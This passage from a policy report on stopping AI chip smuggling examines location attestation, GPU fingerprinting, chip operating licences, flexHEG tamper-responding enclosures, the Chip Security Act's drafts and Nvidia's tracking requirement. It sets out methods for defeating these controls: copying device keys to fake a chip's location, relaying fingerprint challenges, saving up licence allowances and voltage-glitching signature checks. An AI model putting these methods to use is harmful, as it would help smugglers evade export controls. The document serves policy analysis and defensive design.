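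The Milan attack shows how a shared flaw makes an attack easier to repeat. Each processor has a different root secret, so the attacker has to extract them one by one. But the flaws are the same in every Milan processor, and nobody has to repeat the research. Shen and Qin have published working code. One version of their attack restarts the server 256 times, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes a restart, and a program could do this on hundreds of servers at once. By contrast, opening a package with a focused ion beam takes skilled work and expensive equipment for every chip, even after someone has perfected the method.

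To break all the chips at once, an attacker would need a secret that they share or the maker's own signing key. Someone who stole the key Nvidia uses to certify its chips could invent any number of genuine-looking chips. A fairly simple defence for location checks is for the factory to record each chip's public number before sale. The verifier can then compare replies with that record and reject a new key presented as an existing chip's. The record would be a useful addition to the chip register that IAPS and CNAS want.

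### Could a verifier notice the copy?

If chip 4711 were smuggled from Johor to Shenzhen, a copy of its key could answer the verifier from Johor. The new owner in Shenzhen would keep the real chip from answering, so the verifier would see only one chip 4711, in the right place. The copy would be easy to spot if the real chip also answered, because the verifier would see chip 4711 in Johor and, a minute later, in Shenzhen.

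The duplicate could still come to light by accident. When Malaysian customs officers stop a crate of servers, investigators can read the chips' ID numbers. If the registered data centre is still sending valid responses for a chip in the crate, someone has copied that chip's key. Investigators could also check the monitoring pages that Lava found, which listed the unique IDs of GPUs at Chinese addresses. Those pages are unsigned, so a match would be a lead rather than proof. Even one confirmed match would cast doubt on every other chip registered at the same address.

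Duplicates would be much easier to catch if the real chip had to make regular contact. Location checks alone don't require this, but an operating licence could, if the chip in Shenzhen had to request each renewal with its own key.

Revocation has the same weakness, because Nvidia has to know which keys to revoke. A well-run theft causes no failed checks, and the broker is unlikely to report it. Even if Nvidia learned of the theft and revoked all 512 keys, the chips in Shenzhen would keep working. But the broker could no longer use the keys to fake the chips' location, and investigators would have a reason to visit the hall.

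When researchers publish a flaw that affects a whole model, Nvidia can't know which owners have used it. It could revoke the model's certificate, but then honest owners' chips would fail attestation too. It could demand new firmware, which produces new attestation keys, but that wouldn't help if thieves had the fused secrets. A better response might be to stop treating replies from that model as proof and to inspect the largest sites that hold it. If the model were popular, this would quickly use up BIS's few inspections.

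### Fingerprints instead of keys

No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by these differences, so that a thief would have no stored key to steal. In their test, the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier sends a new starting number, or seed, each time. The seed changes the delays in the race, so a recorded answer from an earlier test is useless.

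The researchers tested this on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they made no errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. That is a good result for a prototype, but the interval still allows an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 wrong results in every round of checks on 100,000 chips. It is also harder to tell 100,000 chips apart than 24.

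Other researchers have found similar differences. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measured how quickly a GPU's processing units reach its cache memory. It is the clearest case because it compared two Nvidia L40s of the same model. The two had almost the same average speed, but a classifier told them apart every time from the pattern across the chip. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, found that the pattern on one Blackwell gaming card hardly changed during six hours at full load. Nobody has yet shown that fingerprints survive years of use, transport and large changes of temperature.

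Timing is a more serious problem for location checks, because a smuggler could pass one without copying the fingerprint. A computer in Johor could forward the seed to the real chip in Shenzhen and return its answer. Each of Tee and Happel's runs takes about 2.9 seconds, and a round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, which is less than 1% of that. If the chip ran the test 1% faster than expected, the time saved would make up for the delay. Tee and Happel recognise the danger and mention overclocking, which means running a chip above its normal speed, as one way to gain the time.

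Alpay and Alpay say that combining a fingerprint with network timing detects such relays. That seems too optimistic when the owner is the suspect. The fingerprint takes about 2.5 seconds to measure on a B200, and they time the network separately, so a computer at the approved site could answer the timed messages itself and forward only the fingerprint request. The fingerprint also has no seed, so an owner could record it once and replay it. They designed the method mainly for customers who want to check a rented GPU, and they acknowledge that it isn't tamper-proof.

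Preparation would also take time. Tee and Happel recorded eight runs per seed as the reference for each chip. Checking a chip with a new seed every day for five years would require 1,825 seeds, and recording them would occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours before sale. Weekly checks would cut this to less than two hours. The owner could also run the test as often as they liked and try to build a model that predicts the answers. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests and keeping some back, so that a smuggler who had beaten the known ones couldn't be sure of passing the next.

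Fingerprints may be more useful to an inspector on site, who can disconnect the server from the network before running the test. A disconnected machine that held only copied keys could still sign a random number, but it couldn't reproduce the race inside the missing chip or get the answer from Shenzhen. Testing each chip twice in a random sample of 22 would take about two minutes.

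## Would chips that need a licence to run be harder to misuse?

A location check can show that a chip has probably left its permitted country, but the chip keeps working. A chip with an operating licence would need continued approval to run.

### From issue to expiry

Besides the licence itself, a licensing system needs a meter and a throttle, which limits the chip when its allowance runs out, according to O'Gara and colleagues. In a scheme like the one they outline, licensing would work as follows:

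1. Before sale, the manufacturer writes two numbers into memory that nobody can change later. One is the chip's ID. The other is the licence provider's public number, which the chip uses to check signatures.
2. The operator asks for a licence, and the provider (BIS, say, or the manufacturer) decides whether to grant it.
3. The provider creates a short file containing the chip's ID, a serial number and an allowance, and signs it with a private key.
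4. The operator loads the file. The chip checks the signature, checks that the ID is its own, and rejects the licence if its serial number shows that it is an old one.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. The operator has to load the next licence before the count reaches zero.

Designers can choose what happens when a chip's licence runs out. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the chip in RAND's version drops to 1% of its normal performance. The 512 chips in the invented shipment would then do the work of about five at full performance.

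O'Gara and colleagues relay an argument for metering chips by clock cycles, which are fairly easy to count and closely track the amount of computation in training. But Petrie and Aarne point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that an operator could save up a chip's allowance by leaving it idle. If the broker kept the chips switched off in the rented hall for a month, the chips would reach Shenzhen with their full 90-day allowance. A real-time clock would prevent this, but it needs a battery and protection against tampering.

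### When a chip goes silent

With location checks, BIS has to find out why a chip has stopped replying, and the chip may be training models in the meantime. If the chip needs a licence to run and the operator doesn't renew it, the chip stops once it has used up its allowance, even if nobody knows why it stopped replying.

A chip that stops working after a few months still has some value to a smuggler's customer, but much less than one that keeps working. Suppose chips like those in the invented shipment rent for $3 an hour each. Ninety days of continuous use of all 512 would be worth about $3.3 million, while the broker paid $20 million for them. Shorter licences would reduce the value further, but honest operators would have to renew more often.

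Data centres without an internet connection could use licences too. Petrie and Aarne note that an operator can deliver the licence file by any channel, including a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction.

That convenience would let the broker apply for licences from the rented hall and email the files to Shenzhen, where the chips would accept them because the signatures and IDs were correct. To stop this, the provider would have to check each chip's location before renewing its licence. Ansari describes a proposal of this kind from the IAPS study, "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. At an offline site, an inspector's visit would have to replace the ping, and the licence would have to last until the next visit.

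Even this combination fails if an engineer has copied the device keys. The machine in the rented hall would pass the location check, and the broker would forward the new licence to the real chip. Requiring a licence therefore adds a consequence for failing the location check, but it doesn't make the check harder to fake.

### Attacking the licence check

A customer who can't obtain licences has a strong reason to attack the mechanism that requires them. In one respect, that mechanism is easier to protect than a device key, because a chip doesn't need a secret to check a signature. Reading the provider's public key doesn't help an attacker, who has to replace it with their own, make the chip skip the check, stop the meter or disconnect the throttle.

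Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical attack on Secure Boot, which many devices already use to check their firmware at start-up. The attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply exactly when it checks the signature, so that a bad signature passes. Researchers used this method to make AMD's processors accept unsigned firmware. Chip designers can make the attack harder by repeating the check several times and comparing the results.

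The provider's private key is a more valuable target, because anyone who stole it could issue licences for every chip in the scheme. But the key would be in the provider's building, not the smuggler's, so the provider could guard it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each AI chip to avoid relying on a single check. Each block checks licences independently and controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. If a block has no allowance left, that circuitry stops and the chip's calculations go wrong. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

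An attacker would have to get past thousands of blocks on every chip, but Ansari says the blocks are vulnerable because they are spread across the chip's surface with no single barrier around them. They would presumably also share a design, so a logic error in one would be in all of them.

### The flexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would do the checking in one place and surround that place with a barrier. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expanded in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

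The first component is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and the rest of the server. It can read the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip, sign statements about the chip's work, and block work that breaks a rule. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes an early version of the design, in which instructions had to pass through this processor before the AI chip could load them.

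Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to others across the data centre, is the most promising place for an outside developer to put the guarantee processor. Operators can already replace this controller with one from another manufacturer, and it handles much less data than the connections closer to the chip. They roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its own memory would take computing power equal to 11% of the chip's, compared with 3% for its fast links to neighbouring chips and 0.5% for the slower link to the wider network.

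A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect an intrusion, it erases the secrets inside, including the key used to sign the chip's statements. It can also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

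The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, which authorised parties can change after the chip has been sold. Those parties could be the owner alone or a group of governments, depending on the configuration. A simple rule would be enough against smuggling. The chip would run only with a current licence, which the provider would issue only after a location check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses broader uses in international agreements.

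Owners could ignore an update that restricted them, so each licence can require a minimum firmware version. A chip with older firmware stops working when its current licence runs out. With three-month licences, a fix for a newly discovered flaw would reach every working chip within about three months. But an update can't fix a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, like the one in AMD's Milan processors.

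### What developers have built

Companies already sell several parts of a flexHEG, including Secure Boot, Intel's pay-to-unlock functions and the H100's encryption of its traffic with the server. Nobody has publicly demonstrated all the parts working together on a data-centre AI chip.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported that a proof of concept was under way, using off-the-shelf components costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. The developers didn't intend the device to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which can help identify what kind of work the chip is doing. This is useful progress on monitoring, but very little evidence that an enclosure would keep out a determined owner.

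Ansari's April 2026 review puts flexHEG and embedded off-switches in the category "requires R&D", which covers plausible ideas without working prototypes. That slightly understates the progress of flexHEG, which has early demonstrators, but it is accurate for the complete design. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still listed a tamper-resistant GPU module as a suggested project.

### Putting an AI server in a safe

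Tamper-evident protection is simpler to build than tamper-responding protection because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without leaving a trace.

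Tamper-evident seals deter only people who are afraid of being caught. The customer in Shenzhen has no inspector to fear, so an operating licence can work there only if the enclosure responds to tampering on its own.

Erasing the device key isn't enough of a response. A chip without its key can't sign location replies, but its processing units may still work perfectly well. The enclosure therefore has to disable the chip before the attacker can get past the licence check. Petrie and Aarne discuss these methods:

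- Capacitors store a charge and release it into critical parts of the chip. Manufacturers could add them to existing designs.
- Antifuses are tiny elements that a high voltage connects permanently. Thousands or millions of them could make a chip unusable, but designers would have to build them into the silicon.
- Nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface, burns hot enough to destroy it. This is the most experimental method.

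A gentler approach is to encrypt the chip's firmware with a key derived from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall. Breaking the wall changes those properties, so the chip can no longer decrypt its firmware. This doesn't need a battery, but an attacker who obtained one usable copy of the firmware could load it onto every chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

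The best benchmark is the hardware security module, a sealed device that banks and other companies use to protect cryptographic keys. The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates these devices up to level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on the market, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. *AI Security Priorities* cautions that FIPS 140-3, the current version, doesn't explicitly cover attacks by states.

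AI chips are much harder to enclose because of their heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 could produce more than 86 kilowatts. The enclosure has to release this heat while still keeping tools out. Designers could put a very thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler, or blow air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. They could also seal a loop of coolant inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

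An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one that fits tightly around each chip, but technicians can't repair failed chips in a rack that destroys itself when they open it. The manufacturer could include spare chips to take over from failed ones. However, an attacker who got into the rack would have 72 chips after opening just one enclosure.

False alarms would also be expensive. Suppose one enclosure in 10,000 destroyed its chip by mistake each year. An operator with 100,000 individually enclosed chips would lose ten a year, worth about $390,000 at the price in the invented shipment. That is tiny compared with the $3.9 billion that all the chips cost, but if each enclosure held 72 chips, one mistake would destroy $2.8 million worth of hardware. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that even rare false alarms could interrupt training on large clusters.

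Petrie and Aarne guess that, for a $39,000 chip, adding 1–2% to the cost (roughly $400 to $800) would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% (roughly $2,000) if regulations required it, and 20% ($7,800) with high-level political support. These figures are budgets for designers, and nobody knows yet whether a good enclosure would fit within them.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. A broker would care most about that cost. The invented shipment made a profit of about $15,600 per chip, so even an enclosure that can be opened would make the deal unprofitable if opening it cost more than that per chip, including the chips destroyed in failed attempts.

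### How long it would take

CNAS estimated that hardening these mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that estimate still appears in the 2026 literature. *AI Security Priorities* repeats it for resistance to tampering by states. Ansari adds another four years, also from CNAS, for the new chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar estimate by a different method. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the hardware to all leading designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for those chips to replace older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Aarne co-wrote both.

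Other versions could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update or an added component could be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate, and that a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years. Firmware that requires a licence might even work on existing chips, but it would have only the physical protection those chips already have.

BIS might not have to wait until licensed chips had replaced all the others, because it could require the mechanism only for chips going to countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia. Smugglers would then look for unlicensed chips elsewhere, including second-hand ones. O'Gara and colleagues warn that any delay lets the stock of chips without such mechanisms keep growing.

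### The kill-switch objection

An attacker who takes over a system for disabling chips remotely might be able to use it. In an August 2025 company blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer argued that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers", as Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) reports.

Hackers could do harm without stealing anything, by keeping the licence provider offline until honest customers' licences began to expire and their chips shut down. Long licences and early renewal would give some protection. For example, if operators renewed 90-day licences after 60 days, the provider could be offline for a month without stopping any chips.

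A provider that can only refuse renewals can't turn a chip off immediately, so it doesn't strictly have a kill switch. That may not reassure foreign buyers much, because if BIS controlled the licences, a US government could still shut down another country's data centres within three months. Ansari considers this leverage the main objection to remote disablement and expects many states to find it unacceptable.

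According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that overseas customers will lose trust in its chips and that it will lose market share. That worry may be reasonable even though the company has a commercial interest in raising it. O'Gara and colleagues recall that the Clipper chip never caught on, partly because people worried about their privacy. Transformer notes that ping-based location verification needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, so Nvidia's argument is much stronger against licences than against location checks.

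In their 2024 report, FlexHEG's designers, Petrie and colleagues, say their chips would never send information out without the owner's permission and review. Owners could compile firmware updates themselves from public source code, and the chips could work in a data centre with no outside connection. This is a good answer to fears of spying, but a provider that knows nothing about a chip can't tell whether it is in Johor or Shenzhen. A licence meant to stop smuggling would therefore require owners to give up some of this privacy.

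Another reply is to share control, so that the chip could accept an update or a licence only if, say, three of five governments had signed it. A thief would then need three keys, and a government that wanted to cut off a rival would need two others to refuse with it. But Washington couldn't act alone either, and BIS would probably want that power for export controls. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail how to share the authority to disable chips.

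The designers would also let chips return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. Owners would then know that no later government could take away all use of their chips. But smuggled chips could also return to these rules, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nobody could fix a flaw in the rules without the users' cooperation.

Open designs are the most convincing answer to fears that a chip has a hidden function. Outside experts could study the published design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device could also contain guarantee processors from three manufacturers and follow the majority, so that one compromised processor couldn't act alone. These measures wouldn't reassure a buyer who objects to the licence requirement itself, though that buyer might still accept a licensed chip if the alternative were no American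 chip.

### Foster's plan for 2027

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, has wanted since at least 2025 to stop chips from booting if they lack a proper export licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported this that year and described it as significantly harder than locating the chips.

The Chip Security Act would let the authorities locate chips but not disable them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Foster plans to go further with a separate bill. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that this bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.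 He intends to introduce it early in 2027, according to the Israeli outlet ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*

Much would depend on how often the chip has to check its licence. If it checked only at start-up, a customer in Shenzhen could keep it running and put off the next check for months. A meter that runs out during use would prevent this. If the bill passed in 2027, it might bring in firmware licences fairly quickly, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that building hardware controls into all the leading chips could take until 2031.

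## What does the law require, and what follows an alarm?

The Chip Security Act would require some way of checking whether AI chips sold abroad have gone to China or another country of concern, and it would create a channel for reporting suspicious cases to BIS. It would do much less than the licensing bill Foster plans for 2027. The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Its sponsors have rewritten it more than once since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the changes affect how much smuggling it could expose.

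### From location checks to audits

The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers products by export classification number, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on these products before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. By the same deadline, the department would have had to require licence holders to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

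Cotton's bill would also have given Commerce a year to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. Commerce would then have had two years to require any mechanism it judged appropriate. That could have led to something like an operating licence.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a different version in March 2026. In the clauses Rehman quotes, Commerce has a year to introduce the basic requirement. The longer deadline was already in a July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman assumes industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, explains the longer deadline. That is plausible, but Rehman gives no evidence.

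Cotton's bill required companies to verify a chip's location. The March version instead requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Commerce can choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including ping-based location verification and periodic on-site audits. A chip with no location function could therefore comply if it were audited regularly. That option helps offline data centres, but it also means that the Chip Security Act might not add anything to the chip itself.

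The March requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. Supporters could read the first phrase as an order to demand everything that can be done in practice, while a chip company could reply that anything expensive or disruptive isn't practicable. The second phrase, which was already in Cotton's bill, seems to rule out a method that matures only in 2027. But it also makes it hard for a company to object to a tool it already offered customers when the act became law.

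Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, drafted a softer version in June 2026, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). It drops the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms it recommends, and would then have to require them only to the extent it recommended.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
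|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Show whether someone has diverted the chip | Show whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Duty to report problems to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | At Commerce's discretion |
| Deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | At Commerce's discretion | At Commerce's discretion |
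| Source | U.S. Congress | Rehman | House Rules Committee |

Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could require pings in Malaysia and accept occasional audits in Germany. It leaves out chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres, which would exempt most gaming cards. Commerce could also waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without such mechanisms. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

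Nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area). It also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This wording doesn't ban Commerce from requiring either one, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers. In practice, though, the amendment would be a weak basis for operating licences, which may be why Foster wants a separate bill.

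Both Cotton's bill and Huizenga's amendment would have Commerce estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. Without such an estimate, nobody can judge how much the controls would hinder smugglers. Under the June timetable, though, the estimate would be due a year after the basic requirement, so Commerce might have to choose the mechanisms before knowing what defeating them would cost.

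### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By November the Senate's version included it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the version the House had passed contained no comparable chip restrictions, so negotiators had to resolve the difference.

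On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to give the approval the three bills needed, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The Trump administration had given technical feedback on the chip measures without endorsing them.

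The negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland reported the agreement on 4 December, so it could contain the March wording, the June wording or a mixture. Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that companies would still have alternatives to pings. The most important detail is whether the final text requires reports to BIS about chips that stop responding, because the June wording would let Commerce omit that requirement.

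If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026 and the March deadlines stayed the same, the basic requirement would be due by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030, since Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. Commerce could meet either deadline early.

### Nvidia's own requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced its own requirement that neoclouds, which are cloud companies specialising in AI computing, install its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. Martin reports that the tool is free. During BIS audits, it is supposed to confirm which chips a company has and where they are. CBS News reports that the requirement applies to some of these companies and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to see whether the chips are still there.

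Nvidia gave no start date for enforcement, according to TecnoAndroid, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed neither an enforcement procedure nor a penalty for customers who don't comply. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to them, which would hurt a cloud company that needs new chips every year but not a shell company that plans to make one purchase and close.

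The requirement is aimed at companies like Megaspeed, which matter because they can buy in very large quantities. It would have missed Hao Global, an American company with an empty office and no cloud business. It also leaves out AMD's chips, whereas the act would cover chips from every designer.

Fleet Intelligence already covers about 100,000 GPUs, a respectable start for a tool that customers adopted voluntarily, but by Bloomberg's count Megaspeed alone had imported more. Coverage should grow as the requirement takes effect. Even then, BIS would depend on software that still lets customers enter a location themselves and doesn't check signatures from the older Hopper chips.

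### What Huang told Congress

In his Senate testimony on 3 December, Jensen Huang admitted that chip smuggling happens but said Nvidia had complied with export rules and had never knowingly diverted anything. He attributed the diversion to buyers far down the supply chain, "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

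Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed. Huang said that chips usually arrive inside computers, which data centres may keep in boxes for weeks or months before installing them. Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", he said. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating. The US Justice Department is also investigating.

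Teter made that decision in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying. Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He said he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since some time in 2024, but couldn't remember when he learned about the no-sale decision.

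Nvidia's inspectors may really have found nothing, but a customer had refused to open its boxes, and no rule required Nvidia to report the refusal to BIS. The act's reporting duty would help most in cases like this, if Congress makes it compulsory.

It was also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said Jensen Huang had described Teter as responsible, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it, The Korea Times reports. Jensen Huang acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a top Megaspeed executive, that he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government. He denied giving her sensitive information. In its November announcement, Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer, who reports to both Jensen Huang and the board. Direct access to the board is useful, but Nvidia would still be investigating its own best customers, a conflict of interest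 that CSET's certified third party would avoid.

### The case against a mandate

The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that tracking is "potentially infeasible" is now much weaker, mainly because Nvidia itself now requires a tracking tool, and less because of what Nvidia staff reportedly told Foster. The association also called tracking "untested", which is still fair because the public demonstrations haven't involved owners who want to cheat.

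Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist controls that might reduce its sales. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier chip bill, Eastland reports. But firms that sell location-tracking software also have an interest, since a mandate would bring them customers who have to buy. Their claims that tracking is easy deserve as much suspicion as chipmakers' claims that it is hard. Commerce could settle much of this dispute by paying an independent team to try to cheat the tracking system before approving it.

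The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location verification could compromise the systems that the chips power, including those of allied countries. The risk depends heavily on the design. A small program that only signs random numbers gives an attacker little to exploit, though any program that runs on every server in a data centre is worth attacking. The location records may be the greater danger, because whoever runs the landmark servers would know where much of the world's AI computing power is, and foreign spies would want that information.

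Huizenga's amendment partly answers this, because it does not instruct anyone to require mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Operators who still don't trust the software can choose the audit option instead. Neither measure protects the central record of where the chips are.

Foreign customers' trust is harder to secure by law. A bank in Singapore might object to the US government checking on its equipment even if the tracking program is technically harmless. The act's sponsors offer such customers a possible benefit in return. Cotton's bill says that better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. An honest buyer in Malaysia, who now needs a licence because other buyers have smuggled chips, would be better off under that arrangement. But Cotton's bill and Huizenga's amendment only call for Commerce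 to recommend where it could relax controls and don't require it to relax any, so the customer would have to accept tracking first and hope for easier licences later.

Supporters mostly argue from national security. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, presented the act to lawmakers as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. The act provides a way to detect smuggling but no power to disable a chip, so it can prevent smuggling only if someone acts on the findings.

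### From the alarm to the investigation

Suppose 512 chips at a neocloud in Johor have responded to every check for six months, and one night they all stop responding. If the chips run Fleet Intelligence, the customer and Nvidia could see this, because the software reports to both. BIS would know only if one of them told the agency.

Cotton's bill would have required a report only if a licence holder had "credible information" of diversion or tampering. A lawyer could argue that silence isn't credible information, since cables often fail. The March version is much stronger because it requires licence holders to report silence after the grace period.

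BIS would then have to find out what had happened. It could ask the exporter for sales records, compare the chips' ID numbers with other reports and question the neocloud. The act would let Commerce demand information about each chip and its current user. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce could demand it from anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security, so a distributor couldn't refuse merely because someone else held the licence.

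Someone may still have to look inside the building, and American agents have no authority to search buildings in Malaysia. BIS can ask the neocloud to let its officers in, usually with the host government's help, or ask the Malaysian authorities to use their own powers. Malaysia has good grounds to act if someone exported the chips without the permit it requires. A government with no such rule might have no local crime to investigate.

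BIS may also be short of resources, even with the budget the administration has requested. Cotton's bill gave Commerce several new duties but authorised no money for them. A location system would produce leads every day, but agents can spend months on a criminal investigation of one smuggling ring.

The Megaspeed affair shows how slowly an investigation can proceed even after a large alarm. By Huang's account, government investigations had begun by 2024, yet at the end of 2026 investigators still hadn't publicly established whether Megaspeed's missing chips were in China. A chip register would have shortened the work, but it couldn't have forced a physical inspection.

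BIS has stronger powers once it can prove a violation. The act would treat breaches as violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful offence. BIS can also refuse a company's future licences or put it on the Entity List. These penalties matter much more to a server maker with American customers than to a hired director in a country that won't extradite, or to a buyer in Shenzhen who never planned to deal with an American company directly.

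### Why chips rarely come back

If the 512 chips have reached China, BIS will probably never recover them. It has no power to seize property there, and the Chinese government has little reason to help enforce a rule meant to deprive Chinese companies of computing power. The new owner can therefore keep running the chips in an ordinary data centre.

The main publicly known seizures, in Atlanta, New Jersey and Kuala Lumpur, all took place before the chips reached China, when location checks are least useful. An alarm helps recover a shipment only if it goes off while the chips are still in the warehouse or in transit.

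More often, the alarm would be useful because it could help stop the next shipment. Hao Global bought chips over about eight months, and the company in the Super Micro case kept ordering for two years. If BIS had learned after the first few weeks that servers were disappearing, it could have told suppliers to stop filling orders. It might also have found the freight company or reseller the smugglers were using. But a warning doesn't stop a scheme by itself, and Hao Global's continued for about three months after agents seized some of its chips.

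### How many alarms would be real?

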